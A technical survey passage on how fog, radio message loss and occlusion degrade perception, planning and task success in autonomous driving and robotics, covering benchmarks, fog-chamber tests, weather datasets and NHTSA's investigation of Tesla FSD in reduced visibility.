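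Random deletion also drops each packet independently, while real losses often come in runs. How long a run lasts depends on the cause. At 5.9 GHz, a car at 50 km/h moves about 27 wavelengths between messages sent 100 milliseconds apart, so the pattern of reflections has changed completely by the next message. Fading from reflections may then affect consecutive messages almost independently. But if the cars and their surroundings are still, the weak signal can persist. Shadowing lasts longer even at speed. If a car passes a 15 m truck at a relative speed of 50 km/h, the truck blocks its radio path for about a second, or ten or eleven messages.

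Liu and colleagues varied the noise over time by splitting each feature map into slots and drawing a separate disturbance for each slot. As the variation grew, plain fusion lost more than half of its AP, while Coop-WD lost less than 5%. This tests fluctuation within a message, but separate draws can't produce a blockage that lasts for ten messages in a row.

A two-state model, which engineers call the Gilbert–Elliott model, is a simple way to add such runs. In its simplest form, the link is either good and delivers every message, or bad and delivers none, and it has a fixed chance of switching state after each message. Suppose the link is bad 10% of the time and a bad spell lasts ten messages on average. Independent losses at the same overall rate give a very different picture:

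| Messages lost in a row, from a randomly chosen moment | Independent losses | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.9% |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m without its partner's help when ten messages in a row are lost. If the losses are unrelated to the scene, a detector that handles each frame separately would have the same expected recall under both patterns, because both remove 10% of the messages. The difference appears only when the experiment follows the car over time and records how long each gap lasts or whether the car still stops.

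## Tests of whole tasks: driving, navigation and manipulation

A detection score doesn't measure whether worse detection makes a car brake too late or a robot fail at its task. The outcome also depends on the planner, the program that turns detections into actions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed detected objects to two planners and let each drive for 16 seconds at a time. A run succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no rule and did not stall. Given the true position of every object in view, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of runs and Diffusion Planner in 56.8%.

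Better detections helped the PDM-Closed planner succeed more often with all three detectors tested, mainly by preventing collisions, but helped Diffusion Planner with only two of them. A loss in detection can go unnoticed when the planner is weak, because the planner would have failed many of the runs anyway.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers give the system a recorded drive, have it plan a path at each moment, and compare the plan with the path the human driver took. No car follows the plan. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator such as CARLA, the system drives the car, and its actions change the sensor data it receives next.

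Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat and can use real sensor data, but they can't show errors building up. A car heading one degree too far left is about 1.7 m off course after 100 m. In an open-loop test, the next frame starts from the recorded position, so the error disappears. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of recorded and simulated drives through roadworks, adds that a recording fixes how far the car gets along its route, so an open-loop test can't show a system giving up progress for safety. In fog, slowing down is often the right response. If researchers add fog to a recording from a clear day, a plan to slow down departs from the recorded drive and is scored as an error.

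Closed-loop tests are also limited because they mostly use simulated images, and the other traffic may only repeat recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark built from real traffic recordings, acknowledges that replay makes the interactions less realistic. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of a driving system and found that those that scored better at avoiding replayed traffic tended to drive worse in closed loop, possibly because replayed drivers don't react as real ones do.

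Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested in both open and closed loop. Among seven systems, path error was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest path error (0.73 m) but the second-lowest driving score (37.7 out of 100), while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest score (65.9). Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving, but the scores in their table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

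An open-loop score can track closed-loop driving more closely if it measures more relevant outcomes. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone. It was only 0.45 for collision avoidance, partly because all eight systems had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5. Because these correlations compare different systems, they don't show whether a rise in one system's path error in fog predicts worse driving by that system.

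### Alpamayo R1 in fog

Alpamayo R1 is a driving model that writes a short explanation of its decision along with its planned path (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested it in open loop on 1,996 recorded drives. They applied eight perturbations to the camera images: pixel noise at four strengths, fog at two densities, darkening and brightening. Each plan covers 6.4 seconds with 64 points. The table shows the results for both fog densities, with the weakest and strongest noise for comparison.

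| Condition | Mean path error | Explanation changed | Plan deviated by over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Weakest noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Heavy fog raised the path error by less than 5%. For comparison, a plan that continues straight ahead at the current speed has an error of 6.32 m. Yet heavy fog changed a third of the explanations and moved nearly half of the plans by more than the 5 m threshold.

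Across all eight perturbations, the plan deviated by an average of 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. The deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, at all 64 points, between the model's plan for the perturbed images and its plan for the clean ones, so it is much larger than the typical gap at a single point. Dividing by the square root of 64 gives a typical gap of about 2.7 m per point when the explanation changed and 0.5 m when it did not. The 5 m threshold corresponds to about 0.6 m per point, which is usually well short of the multi-lane departure that Priyadershi and Frtunikj associate with it.

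Many plans can move while the mean error barely changes, because the shifts are often small next to the usual error of 2 m, and a shifted plan may land closer to the recorded path or further from it. The average can still hide dangerous cases. In one example under the strongest noise, the model stopped mentioning the vehicle directly ahead and wrote that nothing needed its attention. Across the eight perturbations, path error rose most in drives that involved a stop signal (by up to 0.36 m) or following another vehicle (by up to 0.34 m).

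Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a change in the explanation as a warning sign. It detected 76.5% of the large deviations in light fog but only 60.0% in heavy fog. The method also needs a clear image of the same scene for comparison, which a car driving in fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

Light fog changed about as many explanations as the weakest noise, which had no measurable effect on path error. Some of these changes may have little to do with fog, because the model samples its words partly at random. The researchers reset the random number generator before each run, but a tiny change in the image can still change which word is picked when two are about equally likely. The visibility labels are also uncertain. The study equates scattering values of 0.3 and 0.7 with visibilities of about 500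 m and 100 m, but visibility is inversely proportional to scattering, so the second figure should be about 210 m if the first is right.

### Path error and collisions by fog severity

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, also used recorded drives, with 5,689 frames from 250 scenes in the nuScenes dataset. They added fog at three severities and measured the path error and the collision rate, which is the share of plans that would have hit something. Each cell gives the path error in metres and the collision rate in percent, averaged over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead.

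| System | Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Medium fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDriveVLM | camera | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.39 |
| RoboDriveVLM | camera, LiDAR, radar | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | camera, LiDAR, radar | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| DriveVLM | camera | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.82 / 0.45 |
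| OpenEMMA | camera | 0.95 / 0.58 | 1.09 / 0.58 | 1.08 / 0.57 | 1.07 / 0.57 |

In heavy fog, the camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM had 74% more path error than in clear air and about twice the collision rate. With LiDAR and radar added, path error rose by only 13% and the collision rate rose by half. Part of that advantage may come from the simulation. The researchers left the radar data unchanged, and they simulated camera fog and LiDAR fog with different methods, so the two may not have been equally thick, as in Dong and colleagues' benchmarks.

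The adapted version adjusts its network on 32 test samples before scoring, so it has already processed some of the corrupted data. In heavy fog, its path error was higher than the unadapted version's (0.47 against 0.44 m), but its collision rate was lower. UniAD's path error, averaged over the three fog severities, rose by 23%, from 0.66 to 0.81 m, while its collision rate more than quadrupled, from 0.13% to 0.56%. A small sideways shift can cause a collision with a parked car while adding little to the mean path error.

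The collision rates are based on very few events. In 5,689 frames, 0.14% is about 8 frames and 0.21% is about 12, so a single difficult scene could account for the difference. The doubling for the camera-only version, from about 10 frames to 22, is somewhat better supported.

OpenEMMA's collision rate did not rise in fog, but it was already the highest in clear air. Its inputs include five seconds of the car's speed and steering history, so it may rely little on the image. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier small network that matched the best path errors on nuScenes using only the car's speed and acceleration. Fog would not worsen such a network's results, but it would be useless in traffic because it receives no information about other vehicles.

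Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tried to recover the loss during the drive. Their method adjusts a small part of the network as new images arrive, and tests whether each adjustment would have made the network's previous plan a more accurate prediction of the car's actual motion. They argue that making the perception part more confident is not enough, because it can become confident in a wrong reading of the scene. On average across several severe corruptions, the method recovered 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collisions on nuScenes, but recovered only 9.3% of the lost NAVSIM score. The two benchmarks use different data, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a method that restores path accuracy may restore much less of the overall driving performance.

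### Closed-loop driving in fog

*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports closed-loop driving tests in heavy fog in the CARLA simulator. A driving program trained on ordinary camera images succeeded on 52.4% of routes in the town where it had trained and 48.2% in a new one. When a second network added thermal information to the images, success rose to 96.5% and 93.8%, with no retraining of the driving program. In the training town, lane violations fell from 5.82 to 0.74 per route.

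The gain shows that the driving program could handle these routes when it received better images, so most of its failures in fog came from poor images. The gain doesn't measure how much fog reduced performance, which would require running the same routes in clear air. The thermal information was also simulated, and real fog may weaken a real thermal signal.

*WZPlanner* (2026) tests four methods on the same 76 roadwork scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night, for a total of 228 routes per method. The drop in performance can therefore be measured against the clear-day runs. Runs in which the car crashes or gets stuck still count towards the score, while runs in which the simulator fails are repeated. Excluding the crashes would have removed the runs in which bad weather did the most harm. Because the foggy runs take place at dusk, a lower score would reflect both fog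 and poor light.

The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for mistakes. In the pooled results, one method had the highest driving score and another had the highest success rate, so the best system can depend on the measure used.

Such scores can also penalize cautious driving. Under one common set of CARLA rules that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes its route in fog with two penalties for slowness scores 49, which is lower than the 50 it would get for completing the route at normal speed and hitting a pedestrian. Studies that use a driving score to measure the effect of fog should therefore report collisions separately.

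### A navigation task that depends on messages

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tests how lost and faulty messages affect different tasks. Four simulated agents share a grid of 20 by 20 cells. In the navigation task, a coordinator sends each agent the location of its next waypoint, and each agent has 50 steps to reach three waypoints. In the perception task, each agent observes part of the grid, and the agents combine their detections. The perception score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

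| Condition | Navigation: waypoints reached | Perception: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect link | 96.7% | 95.8 |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% | 95.8 |
| No communication | 3.6% | 95.8 |
| Most outdated data about other agents | 2.5% | 14.0 |

Navigation collapsed because an agent that doesn't know its waypoint can only wander at random. Perception did not degrade because the messages had never improved it. The agents' own observations were already reliable, so agents that never communicated had the same F1.

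The team combines detections by keeping the highest value that any agent reports for each cell. A missing message does no harm, because the receiver's own detection stays in place. But a false or outdated detection also stays, because no other agent's report can lower it, and the combined map fills with objects that aren't there. Corrupted features also did more harm than missing ones over the simulated radio links in Coop-WD.

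Agents without communication reach only 3.6% of their waypoints, yet they lose 0% of their performance under every impairment, and the area under their degradation curve is 100% of the maximum. Measured from that 3.6% score, navigation with 80% of messages lost keeps only 7% of the benefit of communication, since (10.0 − 3.6) / (96.7 − 3.6) = 0.07.

If the coordinator repeats the waypoint at every step, an agent that loses 80% of messages still has an 89% chance of receiving the waypoint at least once in ten steps, and could carry on from there if it remembered it. The large drop in completion therefore suggests that these agents acted mainly on the latest message. Sending every message twice raised completion from 10.0% to 21.9% at 80% loss, and from 55.0% to 86.1% at 40% loss. When losses came in long runs, the gain at 40% loss was only 10 percentage points (from 58.3% to 68.3%), because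 both copies usually fell within the same run.

The agents move on a small grid with no camera images or physical obstacles. The experiment shows clearly why some tasks depend on messages more than others, but its percentages are little help in estimating how much performance a real fleet of robots would lose.

### Objects out of view or under a cover

A robot that can move may be able to see an occluded object by looking behind whatever covers it. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested this with frontier models controlling a simulated robot arm on wheels in a kitchen. The model can make up to 200 decisions, each time receiving images from three cameras and choosing one movement. The robot has to press a button to signal that the task is complete. The best of the six models, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8% of attempts across all ten tasks.

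Four of the tasks have three levels of occlusion: every object is in view at the start, at least one is out of view, or at least one is under a cover. An object in view can still hide information the robot needs, such as a mark on the underside of a cube. The table gives success rates for the three models the researchers analysed in detail.

| Model | In view | Out of view | Under a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
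| GPT-6 Astra | 28.8% | 16.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.3% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| All three | 19.7% | 9.7% | 12.0% |

Success fell by about half when an object started out of view and by about 40% when one was covered. The robot needs to move to see an object that is out of view, and must also lift or push something aside to see a covered one. The slightly smaller drop for covered objects suggests that this extra handling was not the main difficulty, but with roughly 200 attempts at each level, the difference could be due to chance.

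Liu and colleagues also traced each unmet requirement, such as a cube left out of its bin, to the first mistake the robot did not correct. When an object was covered, failure to gather the necessary information caused 0.94 unmet requirements per attempt, compared with 0.62 when it was uncovered. Failures from wrong decisions, clumsy movements and accidental damage hardly changed. Across all ten tasks, the robot had usually seen the closed drawer or box several times without opening it. Hiding places that never appeared in its camera images accounted for only 1% to 3% of failures.

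The models could perform most of the physical actions when told what to do. In separate tests, the same three models picked up an object and placed it on a target in 90% to 95% of trials. They opened a drawer or cabinet less reliably, in 30% to 60% of trials, but in the full tasks they opened 75% to 90% of the compartments they tried.

A puzzle-box task shows how hidden information can increase the number of actions a robot needs. The box has sliding bolts that block one another, and in half of the test conditions a cover hides which bolt blocks which, so the robot has to find out by pulling them. For boxes with the same number of bolts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.4% of attempts without the cover and 96.4% with it, but its average number of decisions rose by 41%, from 85 to 120. With a limit of 100 decisions, some of the slower attempts would probably have failed. Claude Opus 5.5 could not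 reliably recover the hidden information by trial and error. Its success rate fell from 94.4% to 36.8% with the cover, and about half of its failures involved pulling the same blocked bolt three or more times.

The loss can be smaller when a model can easily look again. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models flew simulated drones to a named target. Four large commercial models reached a stationary target and reported their arrival in 65.6% of flights on average when the target was in view at the start, and in 50.0% when the drone started facing away from it. Turning around takes only one or two decisions, and retention was 76%.

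Decision speed also mattered when the target moved. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which took 3.5 seconds per decision, fell from 87.5% with stationary visible targets to 55% with moving ones. GPT-5, which took 1.4 seconds, did slightly better with moving targets (62.5%) than with stationary ones (55%). The slower model could recognise the target but couldn't keep up with it, and a detection score would not show this failure.

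### When the task loses less than the detector, and when it loses more

A task can survive a large loss in detection if the system gets several chances to detect the object. The simulated child-crossing tests in *CarlaNCAP* showed that occasional detections can be enough. Suppose fog lowers a car's recall from 90% to 50% in each frame, and the car has ten frames to detect a pedestrian before it must brake. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the car would miss the pedestrian in all ten only about once in 1,000 encounters. But a pedestrian who is too faint to detect in one foggy frame is probably too faint in the next, so ten frames may be little better than one.

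Whether a car stops in time for a pedestrian depends on how far away it detects them. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop from 50 km/h and 83 m from 100 km/h. If fog reduces its detection range from 120 m to 60 m, it can still stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one, even though the loss in detection range is the same.

Distant objects can also distort the comparison in clear air. *Divide and Merge* (2025) notes that once a detector is good, further gains come mostly from distant or occluded objects, whose movements are hard to predict. This may be why its model's better detection did not improve its forecasts of other cars' movements. A change in mAP that comes from such objects may have little effect on the next few seconds of driving.

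When a single missed detection is enough to fail a task, the task's success rate can fall further than the detection rate. Suppose a delivery robot must detect 20 obstacles on its route and fails if it misses any of them. If it detects each one with a probability of 99%, it completes 82% of routes. If fog lowers that probability to 97%, it completes 54%. The detection rate is then 98% of its clean value, but the completion rate is only 66% of its clean value. In *RoboQuest*, one misplaced object similarly fails the whole attempt. When an object started out of view, the robot kept 87% of its average progress towards the goal but only 49% of its success rate.

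Errors also grow when each action affects the next observation. A robot that misjudges a cup's position may knock it to the floor, out of reach. A car that loses the lane markings and drifts sideways sees the road from an unfamiliar angle, which can make the markings harder to find. Recorded images don't change in response to the system's actions, so a detection test on them can't measure the detections that the system would miss after its own first mistake.

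## Fog chambers, real weather, radio field tests and accident records

Nearly all the fog in the experiments described so far was simulated by computer. To test a sensor in real fog, researchers have to make fog or wait for foggy weather, and both options limit what they can compare.

### Fog chambers

CEREMA, a French public research agency, runs a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. It is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). High-pressure nozzles spray water droplets similar in size to those of natural fog. Transmissometers measure the share of light that crosses a known length of air, and visibility follows from that share. If half the light crosses 10 m, the extinction coefficient β is ln(2)/10, or 0.069 per metre, and visibility is about 43 m.

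*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes a run in which visibility rose from about 10 m to over 300 m in roughly ten minutes as the fog thinned. A run like this can give a degradation curve for one unchanged scene, with clear air as the baseline.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four car LiDARs in the chamber. They set up a street scene with a parked car, a traffic sign and mannequins of a man, a woman and a child. In fog, each LiDAR reported a cloud of false points around itself, where nearby droplets had reflected the laser. To measure range, a person walked along the chamber carrying a 50 cm panel that reflects 90% of the light. When visibility was below 40 m, the LiDARs lost the panel well short of 25 m, while a car needs about 28 m to stop from 50 km/h.

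The theory of LiDAR in fog gives a similar range. Two of the sensors have a specified clear-air range of 120 m for a surface that reflects 80% of the light. If the return weakens with the square of the distance, and fog weakens it further on the way out and back, that range falls to about 22 m at a visibility of 40 m. For a surface that reflects only 10%, such as a dark coat, the range falls from the specified 50 m to about 16 m. The measured ranges are also optimistic, because the panel always faced the sensor and became wet and shiny in the fog.

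Three of the four LiDARs lost the panel within half a metre of one another, but the street scene showed a difference between makes that a ranking based on the panel alone would have missed. The two Ibeo LiDARs detected every target once visibility reached 36 m, while the two Velodyne LiDARs still had difficulty with the more distant ones.

Bijelic and colleagues compared the distances of the laser points with those in a clear-air scan instead of counting the points. A count would also have been misleading, because droplets added false points close to the sensor, where there were more points in fog than in clear air. The distances matched better when the sensor reported the last reflection of each pulse instead of the strongest, since the last is more likely to come from a solid object behind the fog. Raising the laser power produced more points in thick fog but could overload the receiver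 in clear air or light fog, so a setting chosen for fog can lower the clean baseline.

A LiDAR's performance loss in fog depends on droplet size as well as visibility. The chamber can produce fog with small or large droplets, and at a visibility of about 13 m, all four sensors did worse in the small-droplet fog. At higher visibilities, they did equally well in both or slightly better with small droplets. Reports of chamber tests should therefore include both droplet size and visibility.

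The 30 m length is the chamber's main limitation. For a camera, thick fog over a short distance can substitute for thinner fog over a long one, because contrast depends on the product of β and distance. A dummy 25 m away at a visibility of 40 m keeps about 15% of its contrast, the same as one 94 m away at a visibility of 150 m. The nearer dummy looks almost four times as tall, but a smaller dummy would correct for that. The substitution doesn't work for LiDAR, because distance weakens the return even in clear air and thick fog adds more false points near the sensor.

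The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) has a longer chamber, with fog along a 200 m track. In *LIBRE* (2020), a car drove back and forth through it at 15 to 25 km/h while visibility rose from 10 m to about 80 m. The researchers changed LiDARs during the roughly ten minutes the fog took to build up again, so differences between the sensors' results could partly come from differences in the fog.

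Tests in the same CEREMA chamber compared a standard camera with a gated camera, which sends out laser flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. The tests covered four visibility ranges, from 10–20 m to 50–60 m. By the contrast formula, a target 20 m away keeps about 2% of its contrast at a visibility of 15 m and 34% at 55 m. The standard camera's images should have less contrast than this, because the car's high beams were on and lit up the droplets in front of the lens. The gated camera is less affected because its shutter is closed when most of that light arrives.

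CEREMA has also produced labelled pedestrian images in the chamber by day and night, in clear air and in two strengths each of rain and fog. *Baselines and a datasheet for the Cerema AWP dataset* (2018) tests two detection methods that predate deep networks, so the images are more useful today than the scores.

A fog chamber can provide a matching clear image for every foggy one. *A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023) describes a small robot that stopped at a series of positions in a model scene and recorded each view in clear air, then in fog that thinned as a fan removed it. The researchers sorted the frames by fog density and joined them into videos in which the robot appears to drive through steady fog. The method works only because nothing else in the scene moves.

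The case for radar is based more on physics than on chamber tests of detection, although Panwar and colleagues cite measurements that support it. The physical argument covers only droplets in the air, but water on the sensor's cover can also weaken the signal. Even a radar that receives every echo may fail to distinguish a pedestrian from a post.

### Recorded weather

Outside a chamber, researchers record ordinary traffic and sort it by weather. Fog is hard to predict, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* points out that fewer vehicles and people are on the streets when it arrives, so each image contains fewer objects. Nobody can ask the same pedestrians to cross again a week later in clear air. The main datasets handle this in different ways:

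| Dataset | Real conditions | Clear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | road scenes in fog, rain and snow, with several sensors | clear recordings of other scenes |
| ACDC | road scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night | the same place, with different traffic |
| RTTS | labelled photographs taken in haze | none |
| HazyDet | drone images taken in haze | only for its synthetic images |
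| Fog-FWL | vehicles behind machine-made fog | the same objects in clear air |

HazyDet contains both natural and simulated haze, as Pouladi and colleagues note, so a single score for the whole dataset would mix the two. ACDC comes closest to matching scenes outdoors. Matching the place keeps the buildings and road the same, but the cars and pedestrians that a detector has to find can still change.

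The labels can also make fog look less harmful than it is. Suppose a detector finds 95% of nearby people and 75% of distant ones in clear air, but 90% and 40% in fog. If 60% of the people in the clear images are distant, recall there is 83%. In the foggy images, annotators can't see many of the distant people, so only 30% of the labelled people are distant and recall is 75%, an apparent drop of 8 points. With the same mix of distances as in the clear images, recall in fog would be 60%, a drop of 23 points. Researchers can make this correction if they know the distances, but the corrected figure still leaves out people whom nobody labelled.

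Weather labels can also be misleading. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos with a weather label for each scene. It scored an AP of 27.8 on images labelled "clear" and 27.6 on those labelled "rainy", a retention of 99.3%. They point out that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so this figure may overstate how well the detector copes with falling rain. If rain was falling in a fifth of the "rainy" images, and the detector kept 80% of its score on those and all of it on the rest, average retention would still be about 96%.

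The same detector kept 84.9% of its score on images labelled "snowy". A version trained on daytime images kept 71.7% at night, a much clearer change in the images. None of these comparisons used matched scenes, so differences in traffic or location could have raised or lowered the figures. Visibility or rainfall measured during recording would describe severity better than a one-word label.

### Whether simulated fog predicts the real loss

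Michaelis and colleagues concluded that robustness to simulated corruption goes with robustness to natural conditions. Their evidence was that combined training, which adds copies of the training images repainted in the style of paintings, helped in both. The size of the benefit was very different, however:

| Test images | Standard training (AP) | Combined training (AP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
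| BDD100K, "rainy" | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| BDD100K, "snowy" | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 150 m visibility | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 |

Michaelis and colleagues count Foggy Cityscapes among their tests of natural conditions, but its fog is simulated. On real weather and darkness, combined training gained at most one point, small enough that differences between training runs could matter. Training only on repainted images beat standard training by 3.8 points in the thickest simulated fog on Foggy Cityscapes, but scored 4.9 points lower than standard training on real snowy images.

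Taori and colleagues (2020) were more pessimistic about image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They compared the effective robustness of 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions often gave little or no protection against natural changes in the images. These changes were mostly new collections of photographs and neighbouring video frames, not weather, so the result doesn't settle the question for fog.

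*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores under the simulated corruptions from ImageNet-C with their scores under real conditions in ACDC. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that a straight line predicts the real scores exactly from the simulated ones.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
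|---|---|---|
| average of all | average of all | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

Scores in simulated fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog (a correlation of 0.349, squared), and simulated frost predicts real-fog scores better. This is probably partly because ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with distance. The result is a strong reason not to substitute that corruption for real fog, but simulated fog based on depth could predict the scores better.

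Even the correlation of 0.867 for snow does not show that the simulation predicts how much performance a model will lose. If every model scored half as high in real snow as in simulated snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the predicted scores would be twice the real ones. Better models also tend to score higher in all conditions, which can produce a high correlation by itself. A harder test would compare each model's drop from its clean score, or its effective robustness, between real and simulated snow.

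In 2026, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* tested its own program, Clear2Fog, which estimates the distance to each part of a photograph and uses those distances to add fog at a chosen visibility. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 images from the Waymo driving dataset, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested it on real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog. They also tested an older set of simulated fog images, Multifog KITTI. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

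| Training images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| Waymo, clear | 0.0653 ± 0.0006 |
| Waymo, simulated fog at 150 m visibility | 0.0630 ± 0.0010 |
| Waymo, simulated fog at 50 to 300 m | 0.0590 ± 0.0010 |
| KITTI, clear | 0.0603 ± 0.0032 |
| Multifog KITTI, simulated fog | 0.0597 ± 0.0015 |

Training on simulated fog gave no advantage in real fog, though a test on simulated fog alone would have made it look useful. In simulated fog, the detectors trained without fog lost a noticeable part of their scores, and both versions of Faster R-CNN trained with fog scored about 0.319 at 150 m.

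All five scores are so low, though, that something other than fog must be lowering them. On clear Waymo images, the clear-trained detector averaged 0.335 over its three classes. Dividing 0.0653 by that gives a retention of 19%, but this figure also reflects the change to a dataset with different places, cameras and labels. A score on clear images from Seeing Through Fog would have separated the effect of fog from these other differences. If those differences account for most of the loss, a benefit from fog training could be too small to see.

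After training on real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, the detector had an mAP of 0.2553 on the held-out ones. That is about four times the earlier scores, although those came from the whole foggy set. Some of the improvement comes from learning the cameras and labels rather than the fog. Training on simulated fog first and real fog second gave 0.2357 to 0.2487 at the usual learning rate, worse than real fog alone. A learning rate ten times higher raised this to between 0.2567 and 0.2670.

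That improvement is less convincing than it looks because the researchers compared learning rates on the test images, while the score for real fog alone comes from the usual rate. The largest gain, 0.0117, also came from the older Multifog KITTI images. The largest gain with Clear2Fog's Waymo images was 0.0057.

In 440 comparisons, 22 people judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than the older ones 93% of the time, but detectors trained on the older images did at least as well. When both methods used the same distance estimates, detection after training did not differ significantly. People may judge fog by its colour and the look of the sky, while a detector relies on edges and shapes. How realistic a simulation looks is therefore poor evidence that it will predict how much performance a detector loses in fog.

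Pouladi and colleagues cite two studies with better results. Hahner and colleagues found that simulated LiDAR fog can improve detection in real fog. *SynFog* simulates the whole process from light source to camera and reports better transfer to real fog than simpler methods. On balance, simulated fog can help train a detector, but the cloud texture from ImageNet-C is a poor way to rank models for real fog. Predicting the size of the loss is harder still and would require matched clear and foggy scenes, which few outdoor datasets have.

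### Radio links on real roads

The loss is easier to measure for radio than for fog, because a lost message still exists at the sender. If two cars record their sensor data, every message they send, and which messages arrive, engineers can run the detector on the same drive three times, once with all the messages, once with only those that arrived, and once with none. This gives perfect-link, actual and no-link scores for identical scenes, a comparison that no outdoor fog recording allows.

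The road tests described earlier each supply only part of the evidence on how real channel fading affects detection. Sun and colleagues measured how often messages arrived, but not what a car detected with them. Yang and colleagues compared a working link with no link, but did not test conditions in which fading causes only some messages to fail. The fading experiments on the V2V4Real recordings used real LiDAR data but a simulated channel.

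These tests therefore cannot confirm the curves from simulated channels. To do that, engineers would need to record the SNR for each message and plot detection against it. The average SNR over a drive is not enough, because the same average can come from a steady link or from a strong one that a truck blocks for several seconds.

Field tests also have to be longer when losses are clustered. At ten messages a second, a ten-minute drive yields 6,000 messages. If 5% are lost independently, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate is about 4.4% to 5.6%. If losses instead come in runs of ten messages on average, as in the two-state model, the interval widens to about 2.7% to 7.3%, because the drive contains only about 30 separate gaps. Driving past the same junction again would measure the loss rate there more precisely, but the rate on a different street could be very different.

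Replaying recorded messages is an open-loop test, so it can show that a car would have failed to detect a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have slowed down when the messages stopped. For a remote-controlled robot, delay also changes how the operator steers, so the test has to degrade the link while someone is driving.

### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Accident records cover real outcomes in traffic. The most relevant case for fog is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD uses only cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

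NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), the opening document, estimates that 2.4 million vehicles had the software. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the case covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency was also reviewing six more recent incidents.

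NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024 and, by its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

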